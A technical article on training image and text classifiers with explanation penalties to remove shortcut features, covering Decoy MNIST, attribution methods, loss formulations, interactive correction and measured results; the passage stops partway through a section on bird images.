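# Does penalizing wrong-reason explanations remove shortcuts or only relocate them?

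## What is a wrong reason, and what would it mean to remove it?

Image and text classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, are mostly neural networks, functions with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers. Training tunes those numbers until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. It scores only the match, regardless of which part of the input produced it, so a network can give right answers for a reason no person would accept, such as using the photographer's tag in the corner of a picture and ignoring the animal. One remedy is an explanation penalty, an extra term in the training objective that grows when a computed explanation of the output gives weight to features someone has marked as irrelevant. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) still treats it as an open empirical question whether such training changes what the network relies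 on or mainly changes the explanation.

### Shortcuts, core features and shifts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures that followed this pattern, but did no better than random guessing on pictures that broke it. Position was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not after the data change. Shape was the core feature, which makes the label correct and keeps predicting it after the change. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift. A pneumonia classifier also relied on a shortcut. It did well on X-rays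 from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones, because it had learned to recognize the hospital, for example by a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of photographs labelled "landbird" or "waterbird", in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The background is a shortcut if the aim is to classify birds by their own characteristics, but it is the core feature, and plumage the distraction, if the aim is to classify them by habitat. The images and labels are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which solution the designer intended.

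Averages can hide reliance on a shortcut. Suppose 95 of every 100 waterbirds in a test set sit in front of water, and 95 of every 100 landbirds in front of land. A classifier that uses only the background scores 95 percent overall and zero on landbirds over water. Researchers therefore split the test cases into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value, and report worst-group accuracy, which Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define as the minimum over the groups $g$:

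$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{wg}}(f)=\min_{g}\;\Pr_{(x,y)\sim g}\,[\,f(x)=y\,]$$

### Decoy MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) uses it to study wrong reasons by adding a 4×4 grey square to a randomly chosen corner of every image. In the training images, the shade of the square encodes the digit $y$ by the rule $255-25y$, where 255 is white, so a zero gets a white square and a nine gets a nearly black one (shade 30). In the test images, the shade is random. The pen strokes are the core feature, the shade is the shortcut, and the change from digit-coded to random shades is the distribution shift.

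On plain MNIST, Ross and colleagues' network (two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 units) scored 98 percent in training and 96 percent at test. When the same architecture was trained without any penalty on Decoy MNIST, the squares raised training accuracy to 99.6 percent but lowered test accuracy to 55 percent. Random guessing would score 10 percent, so the network had also learned something about strokes. A network can therefore rely on a shortcut more or less heavily, and that reliance can be removed in part or in full. The benchmark was still in use eight years later, when *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) tested a newer penalty on it.

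### What the explainers measure

Penalizing a wrong reason requires computing it first. An attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output, and an explainer is a method that computes attributions. Five kinds of explainer recur in this literature, and they measure different things.

Input gradients take the least computation. For a Decoy MNIST image, they are 784 numbers, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes them all. On a laptop, this took Ross and colleagues 45 microseconds per image, compared with 1.54 seconds for LIME. However, gradients only measure the effect of very small changes. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a feature can change the prediction substantially and still have a gradient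 near zero wherever the function is locally flat.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to repair this. The user picks a baseline input $b$, for images usually a black one, and the method averages the gradients along the straight line from $b$ to the actual input $x$. If $g_i(z)$ is the gradient for feature $i$ at a point $z$ on that line, the feature's score is its distance from the baseline times the average of $g_i$:

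$$\text{score}_i=(x_i-b_i)\cdot\int_0^1 g_i\big(b+t\,(x-b)\big)\,dt$$

Their example is a network with one input that computes $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$. The output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the plain gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline, $x=0$. Along the path between them, the slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the integral gives an average slope of 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. In general, the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. But they depend on the choice of baseline. Any pixel that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero, including a black pixel against a black baseline, even if its blackness affects the network's output.

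GradCAM, introduced in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), uses the internal layers of a convolutional network. These networks pass an image through many small pattern detectors and record in "feature maps" where each pattern occurs. GradCAM takes the gradient of a class score with respect to each map in the last convolutional layer, averages it over all positions to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heat map, 14×14 cells in the paper's networks, of regions that support the class. It leaves out fine detail and evidence against the class. The method also doesn't work on networks without convolutional layers, such as Ross and colleagues', because they have no feature maps.

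LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), uses only the network's inputs and outputs. For an image, it divides the pixels into patches of similar pixels, greys out random subsets of the patches, and records the network's output each time. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants closer to the original, and uses the coefficients as attributions. LIME can therefore detect the effects of large changes that a gradient misses, but only for the kinds of changes it tests. The paper gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro", a rule that cannot be expressed by the presence or absence of patches.

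In text models, an attention layer forms a weighted average of the network's representations of the words. The weights sum to one and look like a ranking of the words by importance. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that in recurrent networks this ranking matched other measures poorly. On film reviews, its rank correlation with gradients was about 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order. For one negative review, they replaced weights that highlighted "waste" with weights that highlighted "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) disputed their conclusion, partly because they had searched for the alternative weights separately for each input. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026) described the matter as still contested and turned to a more direct test,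 which shifts the attention and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

Explainers often give different explanations for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations. A penalty must use one explainer, called the guided explainer, and if that one shows no shortcut, this is only weak evidence that the others would show none.

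### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible when it matches what a human would give, and faithful when it matches what the model computes. For the unpenalized Decoy MNIST network, a heat map concentrated on the corner square is largely faithful but quite implausible. A map showing only the pen strokes would be plausible but would mislead readers about what the network computes.

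Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting explanations, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Human judgement measures plausibility instead. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, and give the example of a judge who mistakes such an explanation for a model's actual reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend. In explanation penalties, the mask that marks input parts as relevant or irrelevant records a human view of the task, so a closer match between attributions and mask is a gain in plausibility. Showing anything more requires separate evidence.

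That evidence is hard to get from explanations alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available proxies can give different results. Jacovi and Goldberg call for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attributions do not estimate what would happen if someone intervened on a feature. When the suspected feature is known, a plainer test is to intervene on it and see what happens.

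### Four things a penalty can do

Suppose a researcher marks the corner squares of all Decoy MNIST images as irrelevant and retrains the network with a penalty on the attributions inside them (Ross and colleagues penalize squared input gradients). After the penalty falls, the researcher takes an image of a seven and changes its corner square from shade 80 to shade 180, the code for a three, without changing the strokes.

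Removing a shortcut means that changing it no longer changes the output, and that no other shortcut has taken its place. For an image of a seven, the output stays a seven when the shortcut changes, and under any other change that leaves the strokes readable. Accuracy on the randomized test images also comes close to the 96 percent reached on plain MNIST.

The output may instead flip to a three even though the guided explainer shows nothing in the corner. The flat stretch in Sundararajan and colleagues' example shows how this can happen with input gradients. Brightening the square by one grey level has no effect, so the gradient there is zero and adds nothing to the penalty, but brightening it by a hundred levels still changes the answer. A held-out explainer, used only as a check and not in training, might reveal this dependence, particularly if it makes large changes to the input, as LIME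 does.

A third possibility is that the network moves to a different shortcut. This looks like removal at first because repainting the square does not change the prediction, but altering some other incidental feature does. Decoy MNIST contains only one planted cue, so an experimenter would have to add a second to see this, but real data contain many. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity and relied on header words such as "Posting"; with the headers removed, it used the names of prolific posters. Geirhos and colleagues report that deleting applicants' names did not stop an Amazon hiring tool from preferring men, since the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) objects more generally that penalizing wrong reasons does not necessarily produce right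 ones, and adds that a designer who knows the shortcut would do better to remove it from the data. This outcome and the hidden dependence both count as relocation, because the penalty falls but the model either still uses the shortcut in a way the explanation does not show or uses another one.

Finally, accuracy can change for reasons unrelated to what the mask covers. A penalty on gradients makes training harder and the network less sensitive in general. Ross and colleagues note that a mask covering every pixel, which carries no information about what is irrelevant, can improve generalization on its own. In that case, repainting the square would still change the output, and if the change were smaller than before, changes to the strokes would also have less effect. The hand test is ambiguous here, and a better test is a control run that applies an equally strong penalty to randomly chosen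 pixels. If accuracy rises by the same amount, the improvement did not come from knowing where the squares were.

Dembinsky and colleagues ran checks of this kind on a larger scale. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and tied the label to a coloured patch, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. After training, they measured accuracy with the shortcut assigned at random. They also measured accuracy on the garment alone and on the shortcut alone, and used the difference to gauge which one dominated. Objectives that constrain attributions raised the share of attribution falling on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy under random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points on average. This shows that a large gain in plausibility can come with a small change in behaviour, though the size of the gap may not carry over to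 other settings because the benchmark is synthetic and the guided explainer was a plain input gradient.

### Why ordinary test data cannot tell them apart

Researchers usually test a classifier on a random portion of the collected examples, which they set aside before training. These examples contain the same correlations as the training examples. In the stars-and-moons pictures, Geirhos and colleagues count at least three rules that solve such a test: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A network gets the same score whichever rule it has learned. Likewise, a held-out Decoy MNIST image made the same way as the training images has a square that matches its digit, so a network that uses the square and one that uses the strokes will both label it correctly. The newsgroup classifier scored 94 percent on held-out posts.

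Test data that contains the shortcut can favour a model that relies on it. A network that no longer uses the squares should score about as it would on plain MNIST, below one that still uses them. Ross and colleagues therefore warn against using validation accuracy to choose the penalty strength when the validation images share the shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues likewise found in 2026 that improvements under random shortcuts often came with unchanged or lower accuracy on test images that kept the training correlation.

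A shifted test set, in which the squares are randomized, reveals whether a network still depends on them, even if its attributions look clean. It does not reveal dependence on a second cue that also predicts the label in the test images, and a higher score could reflect either a change of reason or a general loss of sensitivity. Ye and colleagues make a similar point about worst-group accuracy, which protects only against shortcuts that someone has labelled.

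## How does an explanation become a training penalty?

To train the Decoy MNIST network against its grey squares, Ross and colleagues added one term to an ordinary loss. For images $n$, pixels $d$ and classes $k$, the full loss is

$$L=\underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}}+\lambda_1\underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}+\lambda_2\underbrace{\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{weight decay}}$$

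The first term is cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers. Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network assigns to class $k$ for image $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The cross-entropy for an image is about 0.1 if the correct digit gets a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gets 0.1.

The second term is the explanation penalty. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 where someone has marked pixel $d$ of image $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 elsewhere. In Decoy MNIST, the mask has sixteen ones per image, covering the square. The derivative is the input gradient at that pixel, which here is the gradient of the log probabilities summed over all classes. Squaring it makes positive and negative gradients count equally. Pixels outside the mask add nothing to the penalty, whatever their gradients.

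The third term, weight decay, does not depend on the mask. It adds up the squares of the network's adjustable numbers $\theta_i$, which discourages values far from zero.

The network needs masks only during training. Each image has its own mask because a feature can be irrelevant in one image and relevant in another. Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty over deleting the marked pixels because human markings may be imprecise.

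### Why the penalty shrinks gradients, and how hard it pushes

Ross and colleagues decided against penalizing small gradients on the pen strokes for two reasons. First, even relevant pixels should have small gradients when the input is far from the decision boundary. If a seven is clearly drawn, slightly brightening one pixel of its stroke should hardly change the output. Second, nobody knows in advance how large a relevant pixel's gradient should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant pixel is zero.

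Validation accuracy is a poor guide to the penalty strength $\lambda_1$ when the validation images share the shortcut, so Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are roughly equal. In most of their experiments, this meant $\lambda_1=1000$. A value ten times too high or too low did little harm. With a far larger value, the cross-entropy term becomes negligible and the network does no better than random guessing, which makes sense because a network with a constant output has no gradients to penalize.

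The right penalty strength differs enormously between methods. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared six ways of correcting a model through its explanations and used strengths from 1 to 1,000,000 on the same Decoy MNIST images. They picked the strengths that gave the best accuracy on test images with randomized squares. Someone without shortcut-free data could not choose strengths this way, so the comparison probably favors the methods that are hardest to tune.

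### Why training needs second derivatives

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the loss changes with that weight. The explanation penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so training has to differentiate it again, this time with respect to the weights. If $g$ is the gradient at a masked pixel, the update for a weight $\theta$ needs

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,g^2=2g\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}=2g\,\frac{\partial^2(\cdot)}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

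where the dot stands for the summed log probabilities. A one-unit network shows what this does. Let $f(x)=v\cdot\max(0,wx)$, with $wx$ positive. The slope is $g=vw$, and the penalty is $v^2w^2$. Its derivative with respect to $w$ is $2v^2w$, so each step pulls $w$ towards zero, and the output then responds less to the input.

The software runs one backward pass to get the input gradients, keeps a record of that computation, and runs a second backward pass through it. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, estimate that storing the extra quantities more than doubles the memory needed for a given network and batch. They also object that every component must be twice differentiable, but this is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Ross and colleagues trained with units of the form $\max(0,wx)$, which have a kink at zero, and the slope of such a unit still depends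 on the weights, as the example shows.

### The two-class case

With two classes, the penalty reduces to a form that is easy to inspect. Let $p$ be the probability of the first class and $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its logit, the raw score that the network turns into a probability. Then

$$\frac{\partial\log p}{\partial x_d}=(1-p)\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d},\qquad \frac{\partial\log(1-p)}{\partial x_d}=-p\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d}$$

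and adding the two gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\big[\log p+\log(1-p)\big]=(1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d}$$

The penalty on a masked pixel is therefore $(1-2p)^2$ times the squared gradient of the logit. It is zero at $p=0.5$, however steeply the logit depends on the pixel. The factor $(1-2p)^2$ is 0.04 at $p=0.6$, 0.64 at $p=0.9$, and 0.96 at $p=0.99$. The weak penalty near $p=0.5$ is awkward because a small change to the shortcut can change the decision there.

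The blind spot affects fewer training examples than the formula may suggest, because cross-entropy pushes predictions away from $p=0.5$ and most examples end up with a factor near 1. It matters more for ambiguous images and early in training, when predictions are still near $p=0.5$. It also lets a network lower its penalty by becoming less confident, without relying any less on the shortcut.

Ross and colleagues also tried penalizing the gradient of the predicted class's log probability alone and found the sum over classes slightly more stable. Another reason to prefer the sum is that the single-class penalty would nearly disappear on confident predictions, which make up most of a trained network's output. If the predicted class has probability $q$, the gradient of its log probability is $(1-q)$ times the logit's. The penalty squares this factor, which gives 0.0001 at $q=0.99$.

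With $K$ classes, each with its own logit $z_k$, the same steps give $\sum_k(1-Kp_k)\,\partial z_k/\partial x_d$. This sum is zero when all classes are equally likely, and contributions from different classes can also cancel. For example, an image of a five has a square of shade 130. In a network that uses the shade to classify digits, brightening the square raises the scores of digits below five and lowers the scores of digits above five, relative to the score for five. These effects partly offset each other in the sum, although both come from the shortcut.

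### Penalties on other explanations

This scheme can use any differentiable explainer, not just input gradients. Rieger and colleagues write the general form as a prediction loss plus $\lambda$ times an explanation loss, which compares the explainer's output with a target that a person supplies. Most alternatives are meant to fix some weakness of input gradients.

**GradCAM.** A single pixel means little by itself. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) moved the penalty to the last convolutional layer, where each cell summarizes a larger patch of the image. The formula then uses the derivative with respect to the layer's value $h_{nd}$ instead of the pixel $x_{nd}$. The networks in this study had to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from diseased ones and had learned to use the nutrient gel under the leaf discs, so the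 mask covered everything except leaf tissue.

This constrains the gradients that GradCAM uses to build its heat map. Friedrich and colleagues describe a version that instead squares the normalized heat map inside the mask. Normalizing removes the overall scale, so the network can't reduce the penalty just by making all its gradients smaller. But GradCAM sets negative values to zero, so this version would not penalize a masked region that only counts against a class.

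**Influence functions.** Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, start from the observation that an input gradient treats the trained model as fixed. An influence function estimates how the model itself would have changed if someone had altered a training example. For an example $x$ and loss $\mathcal L$, the influence on the weights is

$$H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal L$$

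where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Inverting it is very expensive for a network of any size, and Shao and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix. What remains measures how strongly a change to each pixel would alter the training step. They sum this to get a score $I_{nd}$ per pixel, multiply it by the input gradient $g_{nd}$, and penalize $(A_{nd}I_{nd}g_{nd})^2$. The score already contains a second derivative, so training needs a third. A product is also small when either factor is small, which means a pixel with a steep gradient may cost little.

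Their mask can take the value $-1$ as well as 0 and 1, and they describe $-1$ as favouring a feature. But the formula as printed squares the mask, so it penalizes features marked $-1$ as much as those marked 1.

**Contextual decomposition.** The explainer behind Rieger and colleagues' method, CDEP, scores groups of features. It splits the network's final scores into a part $\beta$ that comes from the chosen group $S$ and a part $\gamma$ that contains everything else. The split proceeds layer by layer: a linear layer acts on the two parts separately, and at each non-linear unit a fixed rule divides the result between them. The explanation loss is

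$$\sum_{i}\sum_{S}\big\lVert\beta(x_{i,S})-t_{i,S}\big\rVert_1$$

with a target $t$ of zero for a group that should not matter. Because $\beta$ comes out of a forward pass, training needs only ordinary first derivatives.

Scoring groups of pixels also makes it possible to penalize shortcuts that can't be isolated by listing pixels. In one test by Rieger and colleagues, a digit's colour reveals its label, so the shortcut and the strokes occupy the same pixels. The researchers penalized the contributions of individual pixels, which can carry colour but not shape, and did not penalize those of pixel combinations.

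In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) replace the mask with a penalty that expresses a general expectation about the attributions. The penalty can be any differentiable function of them. For images, they add up the absolute differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels, so smoother maps are penalized less. For gene data, they penalize differences between the attributions of genes with related functions, and for patient records they reward concentrating the attribution on a few features.

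These priors need no annotation, but they don't identify the shortcut. For example, a network that used only the sixteen pixels of a Decoy MNIST square would satisfy a prior that favors few features very well.

Erion and colleagues also wanted an explainer without the flat-region problem of plain gradients. Integrated gradients qualify, but need 20 to 300 gradient computations per explanation. Their substitute, expected gradients, draws the baseline $b$ at random from the training data $D$ and the position $t$ at random along the path from $b$ to $x$:

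$$\text{score}_i=\mathbb E_{\,b\sim D,\;t\sim U(0,1)}\Big[(x_i-b_i)\,g_i\big(b+t(x-b)\big)\Big]$$

During training, one random draw per example is enough because the errors average out over many steps. Random baselines also allow black pixels to have nonzero scores.

In a text model with an attention layer, the penalty that takes the least compute acts on the attention weights, because they come from the forward pass and penalizing them requires no second derivative. If $a_{ni}$ is the weight on word $i$ of text $n$, the simplest added term is $\lambda\sum_{n,i}A_{ni}a_{ni}$. For the newsgroup posts, the mask $A$ could cover header words such as "Posting". But a small weight does not guarantee a small influence. In a recurrent network, the representation at each position already carries information about neighbouring words, so "Posting" can still affect the output through its neighbours'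 representations.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, found that when they supervised attention in a model that answers questions about images, its attention maps came to resemble human ones, but it relied on the wording of the questions as much as before. The layers after the attention step could still produce an answer without using the image. The same objection applies to any model, including a text-only one, in which other layers follow the attention.

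Two other families of methods build on these losses. One requires attributions to be small throughout a neighbourhood of each input, and the other penalizes concepts represented inside the network.

### Rewarding the right regions

A mask of irrelevant features is a poor fit for questions about images. In the data that Selvaraju and colleagues used, a model can often guess the answer from the question alone. For example, the answer to about 40 percent of questions beginning with "what sport" is "tennis". But the model also needs the question to answer properly, so nobody can mark it as irrelevant. People can instead mark the part of the image that should matter.

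Selvaraju and colleagues' method, HINT, used records of people who had sharpened a blurred image bit by bit until they could answer a question about it. From these they computed a human importance score for each region of the image. The network's score $\alpha_r$ for region $r$ is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. Human scores lie between 0 and 1 while gradients have no fixed scale, so HINT compares only the rankings:

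$$L=\sum_{(r',r)\in\mathcal S}\lvert\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r\rvert+\lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

The set $\mathcal S$ contains the pairs in which people rated $r$ above $r'$ but the network ranked $r'$ above $r$. Here $\lambda$ multiplies the ordinary task loss. Because the scores are gradients, HINT also needs second derivatives.

A model may look at the right region and still give the wrong answer. In an example from Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, a man is eating a banana, and the model answers "hot dog", the commoner answer in training, while focusing on the banana. Their method, SCR, first relaxes HINT's ranking. Given a set $\mathcal I$ of regions that probably matter, it asks only that one of them should influence the correct answer $a^*$ at least as much as any region outside the set:

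$$L_{\text{infl}}=\min_{i\in\mathcal I}\sum_{j\notin\mathcal I}\max\big(S(a^*,j)-S(a^*,i),\,0\big)$$

where $S(a,i)$ is the sensitivity of answer $a$ to region $i$. A second term takes the region $i^*$ that achieves this minimum and looks at up to five wrong answers, the set $\mathcal B$, that the model currently ranks above the correct one:

$$L_{\text{crit}}=\sum_{a\in\mathcal B}w(a)\,\big(S(a,i^*)-S(a^*,i^*)\big)$$

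This lowers the banana's influence on "hot dog" relative to its influence on "banana". The weight $w(a)$ is small for near-synonyms, so "cattle" adds little to the penalty when the answer is "cow".

The choice between penalty and reward depends partly on what people know. Friedrich and colleagues argue that wrong reasons are usually easier to state, since far more of an image is irrelevant than relevant. Both kinds of feedback are incomplete. Under a penalty, the network can still use any feature outside the mask. A model can satisfy a ranking reward by putting more weight on the right region than on other regions, even if a shortcut still contributes. Friedrich and colleagues suggest combining penalties and rewards.

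Their own test of HINT blurs the distinction because they replaced the ranking with the squared difference between a normalized GradCAM map and a mask that is 1 on the relevant pixels and 0 elsewhere. With a target of 0 outside the relevant region, this formula also penalizes attention to the shortcut, so its results don't carry over directly to the original HINT.

### Counterexamples and the person in the loop

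A person's correction to an explanation can also be turned into new training examples. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) introduced CAIPI, which copies the example, replaces the part the person marked as irrelevant, and keeps the label. The replacement can be random, a fixed alternative, or the same part from another example of that class. For a seven in Decoy MNIST, this produces several sevens with identical strokes and differently shaded squares.

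Schramowski and colleagues explain why this works with a linear classifier, which scores an example by a weighted sum $w\cdot\phi(x)$ of its features. Suppose two copies lie exactly on the margin, the line that the classifier must keep examples behind. Their scores are equal, so

$$w\cdot\big(\phi(\bar x_1)-\phi(\bar x_2)\big)=0$$

The copies differ only in the irrelevant feature, so its weight must be zero. This guarantee does not hold for deep networks, but the method can be applied to any model and needs no gradients. Counterexamples train the output to stay the same under large changes to the shortcut, while a gradient penalty covers only very small changes. With counterexamples, the loss does not include an explainer, so training does not push the explanation to look better than the behaviour.

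In CAIPI, the explainer's job is to show a person what to correct. The procedure, known as explanatory interactive learning, runs in rounds:

1. The program picks an example, often one on which the model is uncertain.
2. The model predicts a label, and an explainer such as LIME or GradCAM highlights the parts that mattered.
3. A person checks both. If both are right, nothing happens. If the label is wrong, the person supplies the correct one. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not have counted.
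4. The program converts the marks into counterexamples, or into a mask for a penalty, and retrains the model.
5. The rounds continue until the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

Earlier systems gave users more direct control. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes EluciDebug, an email sorter that showed users which words it relied on and let them change the words' weights by hand. Editing weights this way is practical for a simple word-counting model, but not for a deep network, whose weights have no such readable meaning.

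Studies of the loop have often not had a person review each explanation. In their benchmark experiments, Schramowski and colleagues simulated an annotator whose corrections were always right and complete. For the beet leaves, a plant physiologist reviewed the explanations once and decided that the background was never a valid reason, and they used that decision to make the masks for all images. The loop also depends on the explainer revealing the shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues show a Decoy MNIST image for which the GradCAM map of an unpenalized network did not highlight the square, although accuracy on randomized squares showed that the network relied on it. A person who saw only that map would not have known that the network needed correcting.

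### What masks and computation cost

Few datasets come with marked pixels or words, and drawing masks by hand is slow, but the number needed can be small. Ross and colleagues built a set of tiny coloured images that two rules could classify equally well. They needed masks on about 1,000 images, or 5 percent of the set, to switch a network from one rule to the other, but only 50 masks when every training batch included some masked images. On Decoy MNIST, Friedrich and colleagues needed only a few dozen masks for the input-gradient penalty but considerably more corrections for counterexamples.

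Counterexamples are also more sensitive to inaccurate marking than the gradient penalty is. When the marks covered only half of each square, the gradient penalty kept almost all of its benefit, but counterexamples lost most of theirs because the other half of the shortcut remained in the new images.

HINT had human attention records for about 6 percent of its questions. Rules can often replace annotators. Rieger and colleagues worked with photographs of skin lesions in which about half of the benign cases, and none of the malignant ones, showed a coloured patch. To find the patches, they divided each photograph into segments and marked those whose colour was far from that of light skin. Wu and Mooney also tried a version that needs no annotation beyond the questions and answers. It takes the nouns from both and looks for objects in the image with similar names.

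Ross and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require knowing the shortcut. They train a network, mark the pixels where its gradients are largest, train a second network with a penalty on its gradients at those pixels, and repeat. Each round tends to produce a model with different reasons for its predictions. The procedure doesn't identify which reasons are right, so an expert still has to choose between the models.

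Computing times are easier to compare. The table gives Friedrich and colleagues' training times for a small convolutional network on Decoy MNIST, over 50 passes through the data, with the penalty strengths they chose.

| Method | What the correction acts on | Strength $\lambda$ | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 96 s |
| Counterexamples | training data | – | 178 s |
| HINT (squared-error version) | GradCAM map, relevant pixels marked | 1,000 | 286 s |
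| GradCAM penalty | GradCAM map inside the mask | 1 | 291 s |
| CDEP | contribution of a feature group | 1,000,000 | 451 s |
| Input-gradient penalty | input gradients inside the mask | 10 | 492 s |
| Right for Better Reasons | influence score times input gradient | 100,000 | 1,009 s |

Such figures depend heavily on the network and the implementation. Shao and colleagues used a much smaller network and reported 9 minutes for their influence penalty and 7 for input gradients, whereas Friedrich and colleagues found a twofold difference. Friedrich and colleagues also had to cap the influence penalty to stop training from breaking down.

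CDEP's efficiency is also disputed. Rieger and colleagues describe it as often far faster and less memory-intensive than gradient methods, but in their own measurements on Decoy MNIST it took 17.1 seconds per pass, against 11.2 for the input-gradient penalty, and used about 50% more memory. CDEP is more efficient when the early layers of a trained network stay frozen, because it then needs no gradients for them. Erion and colleagues add that errors in Rieger and colleagues' re-implementation of expected gradients made that method look slow, and that it often trains faster than CDEP.

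Memory limits can also distort a comparison of results. The skin photographs required a much larger network, so Rieger and colleagues could run the input-gradient penalty only with batches of 16 images and a very low learning rate, and they could not search more widely over settings. These limits may partly explain the penalty's poor score on those photographs.

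## Do penalized models do better when the data change?

On Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues penalized the network's gradients inside the grey squares. This raised accuracy on images with randomly shaded squares from 55 percent to about 96 percent, the level the same architecture reaches on plain MNIST.

Their second test used a table of 100 examples, each combining four measurements of an iris flower with thirty measurements of a breast tumour, in which the iris species revealed the diagnosis. Unpenalized networks averaged 92 percent accuracy over 350 random splits of the data, but only 81 percent when the researchers removed the iris measurements from the test examples. Networks trained with a penalty on the four iris gradients recovered the lost accuracy and scored almost exactly the same with or without the iris measurements.

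Rieger and colleagues repeated the Decoy MNIST test with a convolutional network and averaged thirty runs. Accuracy was 60.1 percent without a penalty, 99.0 with the input-gradient penalty, 97.8 with expected gradients and 97.2 with CDEP. Explanation penalties can therefore change what a network does, and the choice of explainer made little difference on this task. But the conditions were ideal, because the experimenters had planted the shortcut themselves and could mark it perfectly. In the iris table, deleting four columns before training would have worked just as well.

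### Skin lesions

The coloured patches in the skin-lesion photographs were already in the data, which makes them a more realistic test than planted shortcuts. Of the 21,654 diagnosed lesions, 2,282 were malignant. Rieger and colleagues retrained the last layers of a network pretrained on everyday photographs, using CDEP to penalize the contribution of the patches. They measured AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, and F1, which falls with both missed cancers and false alarms.

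On test photographs without patches, CDEP raised AUC from 0.87 to 0.89 and F1 from 0.56 to 0.61. Leaving the patched photographs out of training gave an AUC of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.59, so the penalty did only slightly better than this much simpler fix. The input-gradient penalty, trained with small batches and a low learning rate, reached an AUC of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.46.

The gains may be small partly because there was little to repair. On the full test set, the network that had never seen a patch in training had an AUC of 0.93, the same as the network trained on everything. The most dangerous error is to call a malignant lesion benign because there is a patch next to it. Neither score measures how often this would happen, since no malignant photograph in the collection shows a patch.

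### Birds on the wrong background

In 2023, Rao, Böhle and colleagues, in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, replaced pixel masks with bounding boxes, rectangles drawn around an object, which take much less work. Their best-performing loss rewards the network for placing its positive attributions $A^+$ inside the box, where the mask $M$ is 1:

$$L_{\text{loc}}=-\frac{\sum_p M_pA^+_p}{\sum_p A^+_p}$$

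The sums run over all pixels $p$. The attribution doesn't have to fill the box, so the network can ignore any background inside it.

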